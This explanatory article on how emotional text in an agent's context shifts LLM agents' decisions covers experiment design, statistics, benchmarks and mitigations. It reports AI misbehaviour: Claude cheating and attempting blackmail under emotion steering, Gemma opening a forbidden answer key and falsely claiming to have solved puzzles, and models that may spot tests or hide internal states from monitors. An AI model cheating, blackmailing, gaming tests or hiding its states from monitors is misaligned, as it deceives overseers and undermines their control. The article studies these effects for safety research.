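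*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents cope with altered tasks. A separate model rejected each altered task unless it changed only one component, kept the same goal and correct answer, remained solvable, and ran. A test of emotional influence needs these checks too, along with human readers to confirm that both versions of the email state the same facts.

The test should measure what the agent does, such as which order it places, rather than whether it sounds worried. In Anthropic's coding experiment, steering Claude with "desperate" could make it cheat while its reasoning stayed orderly. The steps before the decision are also worth recording, because agents can reach similar results in very different ways.

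*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) shows that agents can score about the same as people while behaving differently. The agents spent points to reveal the contents of baskets of prizes and then chose a basket. When the game offered one basket as the default, people earned 175 points on average and nearly all the models earned 175 to 179. But people accepted the default 88% of the time, while four models, including GPT-4o, accepted it every time. An emotional email could similarly make a purchasing agent open fewer quotes before reaching the same decision.

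### What each control rules out

The table shows invented results for the purchasing agent. In each condition, the mailbox returns a different email, or none.

| Email in the mailbox | Runs in which the agent gambles |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Unemotional distraction: a notice about resurfacing the car park | 19% |
| Plain fact: one sentence saying that an employee's father has died and she needs to move a meeting | 19% |
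| Matched neutral control: the full email about her father in a flat style | 20% |
| Grieving version of the same email | 25% |
| Flat email about the birth of a child | 20% |
| Joyful version of the birth email | 24% |

An experimenter who compared the grieving email only with no email would report a rise of 11 points. But the car park notice, which has no emotional content, raises the rate by 5 points, so almost half of that rise could come from reading something irrelevant. This is plausible because, on one of the two sets of tasks that Xu and colleagues used, which covers banking, consulting and law, adding irrelevant text did more damage on average than removing necessary information or introducing errors.

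The one-sentence version shows the effect of the news of the death alone. A full-length neutral email can't replace it, because an email that long may need details that are sad in any style, such as the last visit to the hospital. If the single sentence had raised the rate to 25%, the cause would be the news itself rather than the way the employee wrote about it. Here the sentence has the same effect as the car park notice.

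The effect of tone is the 5-point difference between the grieving email and its matched neutral control. The joyful email has almost the same effect relative to its own neutral control. This agent therefore seems to become bolder in response to emotional writing in general, not grief in particular. If joy had no effect, the experimenter could add frightening and angry emails to test whether all unpleasant emotions act alike.

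It also helps to include a cue that is likely to affect the agent's choice, such as listing one supplier first. In ABxLab, order significantly affected most of the 17 models when ratings and prices were equal. If the test can't detect the effect of such a cue, its failure to detect an emotional effect means little. The experimenter has to balance the order of the suppliers across conditions anyway, because an imbalance could easily look like a small emotional effect.

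### Dose, position and later tasks

The dose can be the intensity of one email or the number of upsetting emails. Each dose needs its own neutral control, since ten emails also distract the agent more than one does. Intensity is harder to vary on its own because stronger wording can change the facts, as it did in many of the most intense rewrites of maths problems in *TEMPER*.

A larger dose needn't have a larger effect. In Anthropic's experiment, moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model give away its leverage. In ABxLab, a small price difference shifted choices, and even doubling the price had little further effect. An experiment with only two doses could therefore miss an effect that levels off or reverses.

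The position of the passage needs the same treatment. In the basket game, the computer sometimes suggested a random basket, either before or after the player's first choice. People accepted 35% of early suggestions and 25% of late ones. The model o3 Mini accepted early suggestions more often than people did but only 7% of late ones, although the timing did not affect how good a suggestion was. An email could likewise affect an agent differently if the agent reads it just before placing an order rather than thirty steps earlier.

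To test whether the effect carries over to later tasks, the tester has the agent keep working after it chooses a supplier. The agent might book a hotel ten steps later and pick a courier thirty steps later, and each choice is designed in the same way as the first. In some runs, the software removes the email from the context after the first choice. If the effect persists in those runs, something the agent wrote or did must be sustaining it.

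An agent may also take a risk on a courier to be consistent with the risk it has just taken on a supplier. Some runs should therefore fill the time between the email and the courier choice with work that involves no decisions. If the email affects the courier choice only when the agent has already chosen a supplier, it probably does so through that earlier decision.

### Checking that the emotion registered

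A null result is hard to interpret if the emotional passage might not have registered. Experimenters therefore use a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the intended change took place. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used one outside emotion research, in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. Before testing whether more reasoning protects shopping agents from persuasive design, they confirmed that the higher reasoning setting improved the models' answers on a standard test of careful thinking.

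In one experiment, 3,600 agents based on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shopped in a simulated grocery store. More reasoning weakened the effect of preselected products but strengthened the effect of messages about what other people do. An experimenter should therefore keep the reasoning setting the same in every emotional condition, or test each setting separately.

Human readers can confirm that the passage is emotional, and the experimenter can ask the model to name the emotion in a separate run, so that the question can't influence its choice. Both checks show only that the text conveys the emotion. With an open model, the experimenter can also measure the relevant emotion vector just before the agent acts. If the vector is more active after the email expressing grief but the choices don't change, the emotional information was present when the agent decided but didn't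 affect its choice. If neither the vector nor the choices change, the passage may have been too weak or too far back in the context.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and choose more carefully than it would in real use. It could also infer the hypothesis and reproduce the published findings on fear and anger. Realistic material, such as one emotional email among forty ordinary ones, makes both less likely. Xu and colleagues told the model that wrote their altered text never to use words such as "benchmark", "trap" or "injected".

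They also read 30 failures by one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on tasks it had completed correctly without the alteration. The agent never remarked that anything might be wrong in 27 of them, and it didn't mention suspecting that someone had altered its instructions or data in any of the 30. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can suspect something without writing it down, and the failures wouldn't include runs in which an agent noticed a problem and recovered.

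Experimenters can search an agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested and report how often they appear in each condition. Discarding the runs with such remarks is risky, because if a melodramatic email arouses more suspicion than a flat one, the remaining runs will no longer be comparable across conditions.

### How many runs

In the invented results, the agent gambles in 20% of runs after the neutral email and 25% after the grieving one. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of runs needed in each condition:

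$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.8416\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.20, $p_2$ is 0.25 and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.225. The constants 1.96 and 0.8416 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With these values:

$$n = \frac{(1.157 + 0.496)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}094$$

The comparison therefore takes 2,188 runs, and all seven conditions in the table take 7,658. With only 100 runs per condition, the experiment would detect the 5-point rise about 13% of the time. Larger effects take far fewer runs to detect, and a rise from 20% to 30% needs about 294 per condition.

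A more balanced choice also reduces the number of runs needed. Going from 20% to 25% multiplies the odds of gambling by 4/3. If the agent normally gambled half the time, the same multiplication would raise its rate to about 57%, a change that would take about 765 runs per condition to detect. This assumes the passage has the same effect on the odds in both cases, which trial runs would have to confirm.

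The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. But a thousand runs with one grieving email measure the effect of that email, which might happen to contain an unusual phrase. To learn about grief, the experimenter needs many emails, and runs that share an email tend to resemble one another. The required number of runs then grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

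In this formula, *m* is the number of runs per email and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between emails. If ρ is 0.05 and the overall gambling rate is 20%, the rates for individual emails have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With this ρ and 22 runs per email, the design effect is 2.05, so each condition needs about 2,240 runs spread over 102 emails. With one run per email, the design effect is 1 and the original 1,094 runs are enough. Writing more emails is therefore better than repeating the same few, although some repetition helps identify emails with unusual effects.

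The analysis also has to account for this grouping. Xu and colleagues estimated uncertainty in one analysis by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random, keeping all the models' results for each task together. Cherep and colleagues used standard errors that allow for similar results within groups.

### Many emotions and many models

Testing six emotions on ten models involves 60 comparisons. If emotion had no effect, about three would still be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one would be about 95% if the comparisons were independent. Xu and colleagues faced this problem when they compared the length of agents' runs with and without alterations. Two of their 28 comparisons were nominally significant, and they sensibly did not treat either as strong evidence.

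The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 60 comparisons, a result needs a p-value below 0.05 / 60, or about 0.0008. Detecting the rise from 20% to 25% would then take about 2,440 runs per condition instead of 1,094. If every emotional condition had its own neutral control, the whole experiment would need nearly 300,000 runs.

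The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the results that an experimenter reports, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one. The experimenter sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* for which:

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

All the results up to that rank count as significant. Suppose the four smallest p-values out of 60 are 0.0002, 0.0010, 0.0024 and 0.0400, and the rest are above 0.05. The thresholds for the first four ranks are about 0.0008, 0.0017, 0.0025 and 0.0033, so the first three results pass. Only the first would pass with Bonferroni. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) applied the rank-based correction to all their p-values in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, an earlier version of the basket study. They ran 300 to 340 trials for each model and prompting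 method.

Neither correction helps if the experimenter tries many outcomes and counts only those reported in the paper. It is better to name one main outcome and a few predictions before the first run, for example that a frightening email will reduce gambling and an angry one will increase it. The other comparisons can then suggest new experiments.

### What current robustness tests vary

Researchers already have large frameworks for testing whether agents cope with changes in their surroundings. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on tasks that included customer service and general research. They injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into a fifth of tool calls, changed the format of dates and data fields, and reworded instructions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

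They didn't vary emotional tone. They came closest by adding "Please" and "Thank you" to some questions, and by telling simulated customers to be friendly and relaxed in a version of the rewording that the main results don't use. Under their scoring rules, the model that judges safety should flag an agent that "caves to emotional appeals" and makes an unauthorised exception. Such an appeal concerns the request the agent is handling, so this rule wouldn't detect carry-over.

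Their robustness score could also miss an emotional influence on choices:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with the change}}{\text{accuracy without it}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent would get a perfect score of 1 if it became more cautious but completed just as many tasks, or if the change improved it.

AgentPerturb doesn't include emotional tone either. It alters the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversations, or the tool descriptions. Each alteration removes information, adds irrelevant text or introduces an error, which makes 12 combinations. Xu and colleagues tested ten models as agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on one and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the other.

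The irrelevant text includes small talk, unrelated conversations and backstories of at least 300 words. Adding an emotional version would only require writing the same backstory in a distressed tone and a flat one. However, the framework changes tool descriptions but not tool outputs, where an agent would encounter most distressing documents.

It also ran each version of a task only once per model. Claude Opus 5 scored 32.0 on the harder benchmark without alterations and 28.3 with them. Chance variation in the 25 unaltered runs alone could give the first score a standard error of up to 9 points, so the 3.7-point difference is weak evidence that the alterations affected this model. An emotional effect of 5 points would be just as hard to detect.

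### Emotion beside order, price and recommendations

ABxLab best shows how strongly other cues affect agents. Cherep and colleagues ran over 80,000 experiments with 17 models from 2025 or earlier, and had 30 people each make 50 choices between the same products. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the chance of choosing a product when ratings and prices were not matched. The last column averages the effects of recommendations, special offers and similar lines of text.

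| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |

Most of these cues are more relevant to a purchase than a stranger's grief is. A lower price is a good reason to buy something, and an expert's recommendation is evidence of quality. The order in which an agent opens two tabs is irrelevant, so it is the fairest comparison with incidental emotion. The effect of order varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the first product. When ratings and prices were equal, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 47 points less likely to choose the first product, and GPT-5 showed no significant preference.

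The random suggestions in the basket game are another partly irrelevant cue. With six baskets, a player who ignored an early suggestion would pick the suggested basket about 17% of the time. People picked it 35% of the time, and GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting picked it 60% of the time. Following the suggestion was partly reasonable, because it also revealed the largest number in the basket for free. The strongest reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at their default settings, didn't differ significantly from people. In an interview with Dolan (2026), *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, the lead author cautions that the effects might differ outside such a tightly controlled game.

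The available results on emotion look small beside most of these numbers. In Ho and colleagues' card game, scores were lower after an angry scene, equivalent to a shift of 5 to 6 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B's choices and about 15 in Qwen2.5-7B's, but neither result was statistically significant. For Wang's trading agents, real headlines changed the rate of selling after bad news by only 1.3 points, even though the headlines were relevant to the stocks.

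This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and tasks, and their cues worked in different ways. Calling a product a best seller directly favours that option, whereas an email expressing grief favours neither supplier and can only affect the choice indirectly, by changing how the agent weighs risk. For a model like GPT-5, which barely responded to the order of evenly matched options, a 5-point effect of emotion would be about as large as the effect of order. A direct comparison would use the same agent and the same two suppliers, and change the order of the suppliers in some runs and the tone of the email in others.

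## How predictable the influence is, and what reduces it

If emotion had the same 5-point effect on every agent, a developer could measure it once and correct for it. The influence is predictable if developers can forecast its size and direction for an untested model, task or passage.

The results of Shin and colleagues allow a rough check of whether distress's effect on one model can be predicted from its effect on others. Distress made five of their six models 10 to 23 points more encouraging, while Claude Opus 4.8 became 3 points less so. Forecasting each model's change from the average of the other five gives an average error of 7.4 points, compared with 14.0 if we assume distress has no effect, so testing some models helps to predict others. But the forecast for Opus is a rise of 16 points, which is about 19 points too high.

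The same method fails for the four models that played a card game in the study by Ho and colleagues, because anger made two of them try fewer decks early on and two try more. Forecasting each model's effect from the other three gives an average error of 0.87 in Cohen's d, worse than the 0.65 from assuming no effect. With 18 games per group, some of the differences in direction between models may be chance.

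It is also hard to predict which text will affect a model most. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, tested Gemma 3 27B in several kinds of difficult conversation and scored the frustration in its last reply from 0 to 10. Seven rejections of its answers to impossible puzzles raised the score by 2.75 compared with calm controls, while four rejections on ordinary requests raised it by 4.25. A conversation with a user in crisis, without any rejections, raised it by only 0.58 but had the largest effect on a probe for desperation.

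An emotion's effect can vary even when the same model repeats the same task. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that steered 23 small models in trust games, auctions and other tasks. When three of the models chose their words with some randomness, the direction of the effect changed between repeats in 71 of 378 combinations of model, game, emotion and strength.

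### Why a consistent bias is easier to correct

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent one:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Splitting error into bias and variance has been applied to repeated answers from one model, but it also works for comparing models. Suppose an email expressing grief raises the gambling rates of four agents by 4, 5, 5 and 6 points. The average squared shift is 25.5, of which 25 is bias (the average shift of 5, squared) and 0.5 is variance. A developer who lowered every agent's gambling rate by 5 points would remove 98% of the average squared shift.

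If the shifts are instead −5, 5, −5 and 5, the average squared shift is almost the same, 25, but the bias is zero. Making every agent 5 points more cautious would bring two of the shifts to zero and push the other two to −10, which doubles the average squared error. The developer would have to measure each agent separately, and probably again after every update, since further training can change how a model responds to emotional text.

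### Does reasoning help?

Lin and colleagues found that 18 of their 23 models drifted further from their unsteered choices when they reasoned step by step. In Qwen3 models with a built-in thinking mode, drift and the number of emotional words in the thinking both increased with its length. Lin and colleagues suggest that emotion biases the early steps and that later steps reinforce the bias.

However, steering in a random direction produced nearly the same pattern. Drift under random steering was higher with reasoning in 19 of the 23 models. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's drift was 0.245 under random steering and 0.239 under emotional steering. The table averages the paper's figures over all 23 models.

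| Measure | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Drift under emotional steering | 0.225 | 0.256 |
| Drift under random steering | 0.228 | 0.263 |
| Aligned drift under emotional steering | 0.028 | 0.030 |

If reasoning reinforced emotions in particular, emotional drift should have risen more than random drift. Aligned drift, which is drift in the direction expected of people, should probably have risen too, but it hardly changed. General instability is therefore the better explanation, although this conclusion relies on a random control that needs repeating.

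Longer reasoning makes answers less consistent even without emotion or steering. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, usually at least 30 times per question. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its errors were less consistent in the attempts with longer reasoning, though accuracy was similar. The same was true of agents that took more actions on programming tasks. A long chain of reasoning has more points where a small disturbance can change the conclusion.

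This doesn't mean developers should keep reasoning short. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the models' errors became somewhat more consistent. A model may think for longer because it is struggling with the question, so long reasoning could be a sign of instability rather than its cause. The link between thinking length and drift in Qwen3 may have the same explanation.

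### How small shifts add up

An agent makes many decisions, so a small change in each can matter. If the chance of an unauthorised action is *p* per decision and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* decisions is:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of taking an unauthorised action at each decision, the chance of at least one such action in 100 decisions is 63%. If emotional text raises the per-decision chance to 1.5%, the chance of at least one rises to 78%, and the expected number rises from 1 to 1.5. Yet an experimenter would need about 7,750 decisions in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the increase in the per-decision chance.

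The increase in a run's chance of containing an unauthorised action depends on how long the text's effect lasts. If the text affects only the ten decisions after the agent reads it, the chance rises from 63% to 65%. The chance also depends on whether decisions are independent. Decisions in one run share a context, so unauthorised actions may cluster in a few runs. The expected number of these actions would be the same, but fewer runs would contain any.

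Feedback can also limit the total effect. Suppose an email makes an agent 5 percentage points more likely to gamble, and each result the agent sees removes a fifth of the remaining shift. Over a long task, the shifts add up to 5 / 0.2 = 25 points, or a quarter of one changed decision on average. Without correction, the shifts over 100 decisions would add up to 500 points, or five changed decisions.

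Feedback corrects a shift only if it arrives soon and reveals the mistake. In the card game, the agent sees what it gained or lost after every draw. But an agent that turns down a good supplier never sees what that supplier would have delivered, and an unauthorised payment may look like a successful one.

Negative feedback can make a model misbehave more. Jhaveri and colleagues gave Gemma either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then an opportunity to misbehave, for example by falsely claiming to have solved a puzzle. The rejections raised the misbehaviour rate from 49% to 65%, mainly because Gemma more often opened an answer key that it wasn't allowed to read.

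### Changing what the agent reads

The evidence on safeguards comes mostly from work on other problems, such as accuracy and visible frustration, so it is only a partial guide to what reduces carry-over.

One safeguard is to have a separate model read each document and list the facts relevant to the task, so that the agent sees only the list before deciding. If the agent is choosing a supplier, an email about a funeral should produce an empty list. The best evidence for this approach comes from *TEMPER*, where rewriting emotional maths problems back into neutral ones recovered most of the lost accuracy.

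This requires an extra model call per document, and the extracting model can leave out something important. That model also reads the emotional text, so its list may be slanted. A plain list also wouldn't remove the effect of grim facts, which can activate Claude's "afraid" vector without any emotional wording.

Clearing the context between tasks is more thorough. An earlier email can't influence an agent that starts with an empty context and no stored notes. But the agent also loses useful information, such as which suppliers it has already rejected. If the developer keeps the agent's notes to preserve this information, the notes can also carry over emotional material.

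Clearing the context may often be unnecessary. Gemma's visible frustration fell almost to zero after one neutral turn, even though the rejections were still in its context. Jhaveri and colleagues also found that rejections didn't make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic errors. But its scores on a questionnaire about negative emotions remained elevated after the neutral turn, and the arithmetic result may not apply to close decisions, such as choosing between two similar suppliers.

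Developers can also add calming text. A relaxation exercise partly reversed the rise in GPT-4's anxiety score after traumatic stories. In a similar test by Soligo and colleagues, reassurance lowered Gemma's average frustration from 4.3 to 2 in three-turn conversations, though 10.5% of its responses still showed strong negative emotion. One reassuring message was that finding a solution and proving the puzzle impossible were both "wins". This gave the model another way to succeed, so the effect may not have come from the soothing tone.

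Calming text is easy to add, but both results concern what models write rather than what they decide. The text also puts more emotional material in the context, and it could make an agent careless, much as reducing Claude's "nervous" activity increased blackmail.

### Deciding again from a neutral context

A second copy of the agent can face the same choice in a neutral context, one that contains only the instructions and the relevant facts. Suppose agents choose the wrong option, a gamble, in 25% of runs after a grieving email and 20% from a neutral context. A decision made after the email would disagree with one made from a neutral context in 35% of cases. But two decisions from neutral contexts would disagree in 32%, so nearly all the disagreements would come from ordinary randomness. Sending every disagreement to a person would be expensive, and using the decision from the neutral context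 would be simpler.

Hägele and colleagues found that combining a model's repeated answers reduces the inconsistent part of its errors, but a vote among several copies can't be relied on to remove a bias they all share. If five independent copies read the grieving email and the majority decides, the gambling rate falls from 25% to about 10%. Without the email, the same vote gives about 6%, so the email still adds more than 4 points. The vote makes the agent more accurate but leaves most of the emotional effect in place, and it takes five times as much computation.

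### Monitoring activity and reasoning

A developer with access to a model's activations can track its emotion vectors while the model works. Sofroniew and colleagues propose treating activity linked to desperation or panic as an early warning that prompts closer inspection of the model's output. Jhaveri and colleagues found some support for this in Gemma. Probes for frustration and desperation, applied to the reply just before each opportunity to misbehave, predicted misbehaviour even after controlling for the number of rejections, but a judge's frustration score for the text did not.

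The probes give only a weak warning of misbehaviour. Each standard deviation increase on either probe went with a 0.27 increase in the log-odds of misbehaviour. If the average rate were 50%, a reply one standard deviation above average would precede misbehaviour 57% of the time, and a reply one standard deviation below would precede it 43% of the time. An alarm set at the higher level would stop many runs in which the agent was about to behave well. The probes also may not measure a cause of misbehaviour. Steering Gemma toward desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4 points, the same as steering in a random direction, but the steering was mild, so this is only weak evidence against a causal role.

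An auditor can read a model's written reasoning without access to its activations. Lin and colleagues trained a simple program to flag decisions based on the words in the reasoning, then asked the model to reconsider the flagged ones. This reduced Qwen3-4B's drift only from 0.239 to 0.221, or about 8%, and reduced drift in the four other models they tested by 4% to 9%. Aligned drift changed little, so the audit probably reduced general instability more than any specific effect of emotion. The audit also required examples of steered reasoning for training and an extra turn for each flagged decision.

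This kind of audit has a more basic limit, because there may be no emotional words for the program to find, as when Claude cheated in an orderly way under "desperate" steering.

### Training the agent

Developers can also train agents with unreliable tools and users. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with tools that sometimes failed, returned incomplete or misleading output, or added unnecessary details. Some of the simulated users were vague or changed their minds. On six groups of tasks with disturbances, such as retail service and food delivery, the smaller model's average success rate was 3.8 points higher than after the same kind of training without disturbances. The larger model's was 4.7 points higher.

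Too much disturbance can destabilise the training, so Chen and colleagues started without any and added more once the success rates with and without disturbances were less than 5 points apart. They ran 64 attempts per task and included disturbances in at most half of them. None of the disturbances was emotional, so the gains may not extend to a distressing document. The same method could train agents on angry and neutral versions of each tool output and reward them for making the right choice after both.

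Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to prefer calm responses to frustrated ones, using 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across their tests, with no measured loss in mathematics, reasoning or understanding of emotions. But the training did not reliably teach the model to recover from distress: when the researchers made it continue a reply that was already very distressed, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

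Jhaveri and colleagues also measured behaviour. They trained five versions of Gemma and gave each the same conversation histories as the original model. They trained three versions on Gemma's own correct solutions to maths problems, with calm or neutral commentary, and also trained two of those to find errors. They trained a fourth to play a joyful character, and a fifth on documents that presented failure in a better light. The table gives the changes from the original model in percentage points.

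| Training | Misbehaviour after rejections | Extra misbehaviour due to rejections | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions with error practice | −18.5 | −3.8 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions with error practice | −16.3 | +2.0 | About the same |
| Calm solutions only | −11.7 | +2.6 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful character | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

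The second column matters more for emotional influence, although all five methods look successful in the first. The first three methods also made Gemma better behaved after neutral conversations, and had no clear effect on how much rejection changed its behaviour. Only the last two clearly reduced that change, but they also made Gemma worse at correcting mistakes.

### The cost of removing emotion

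The joyful version of Gemma also caught only 24.5% of the errors planted in its work, compared with 40.5% for the original. A model that responds less to failure may be less inclined to check for it. Jhaveri and colleagues trained each of these two versions only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result illustrates their argument against removing such responses entirely. They think frustration can help an agent recognise that an approach isn't working and try another.

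Training can also hide a response without removing it. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that models trained not to express emotions might learn to conceal their internal states, which would make any remaining influence harder to detect. But Soligo and colleagues found that their training reduced signs of negative emotion inside Gemma as well as in its writing. They still worry that more capable models might learn to hide such emotion.

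An agent also needs to notice other people's alarm. Suppose 1% of complaint letters concern a real danger, and the writer sounds alarmed in 60% of those letters and 10% of the others. An alarmed tone then raises the chance of a real danger from 1% to about 6%:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.60}{0.01 \times 0.60 + 0.99 \times 0.10} \approx 0.057$$

An agent that ignored tone would treat the alarmed letter like any other. This is a particular problem for fact extraction, because frightened people often leave out details that would show how serious the situation is. The extracting model could instead record the alarm as a fact, with its source and subject: "The customer sounds frightened about a battery that caught fire." The agent should see that note when choosing a battery supplier, but doesn't need it when choosing a courier.
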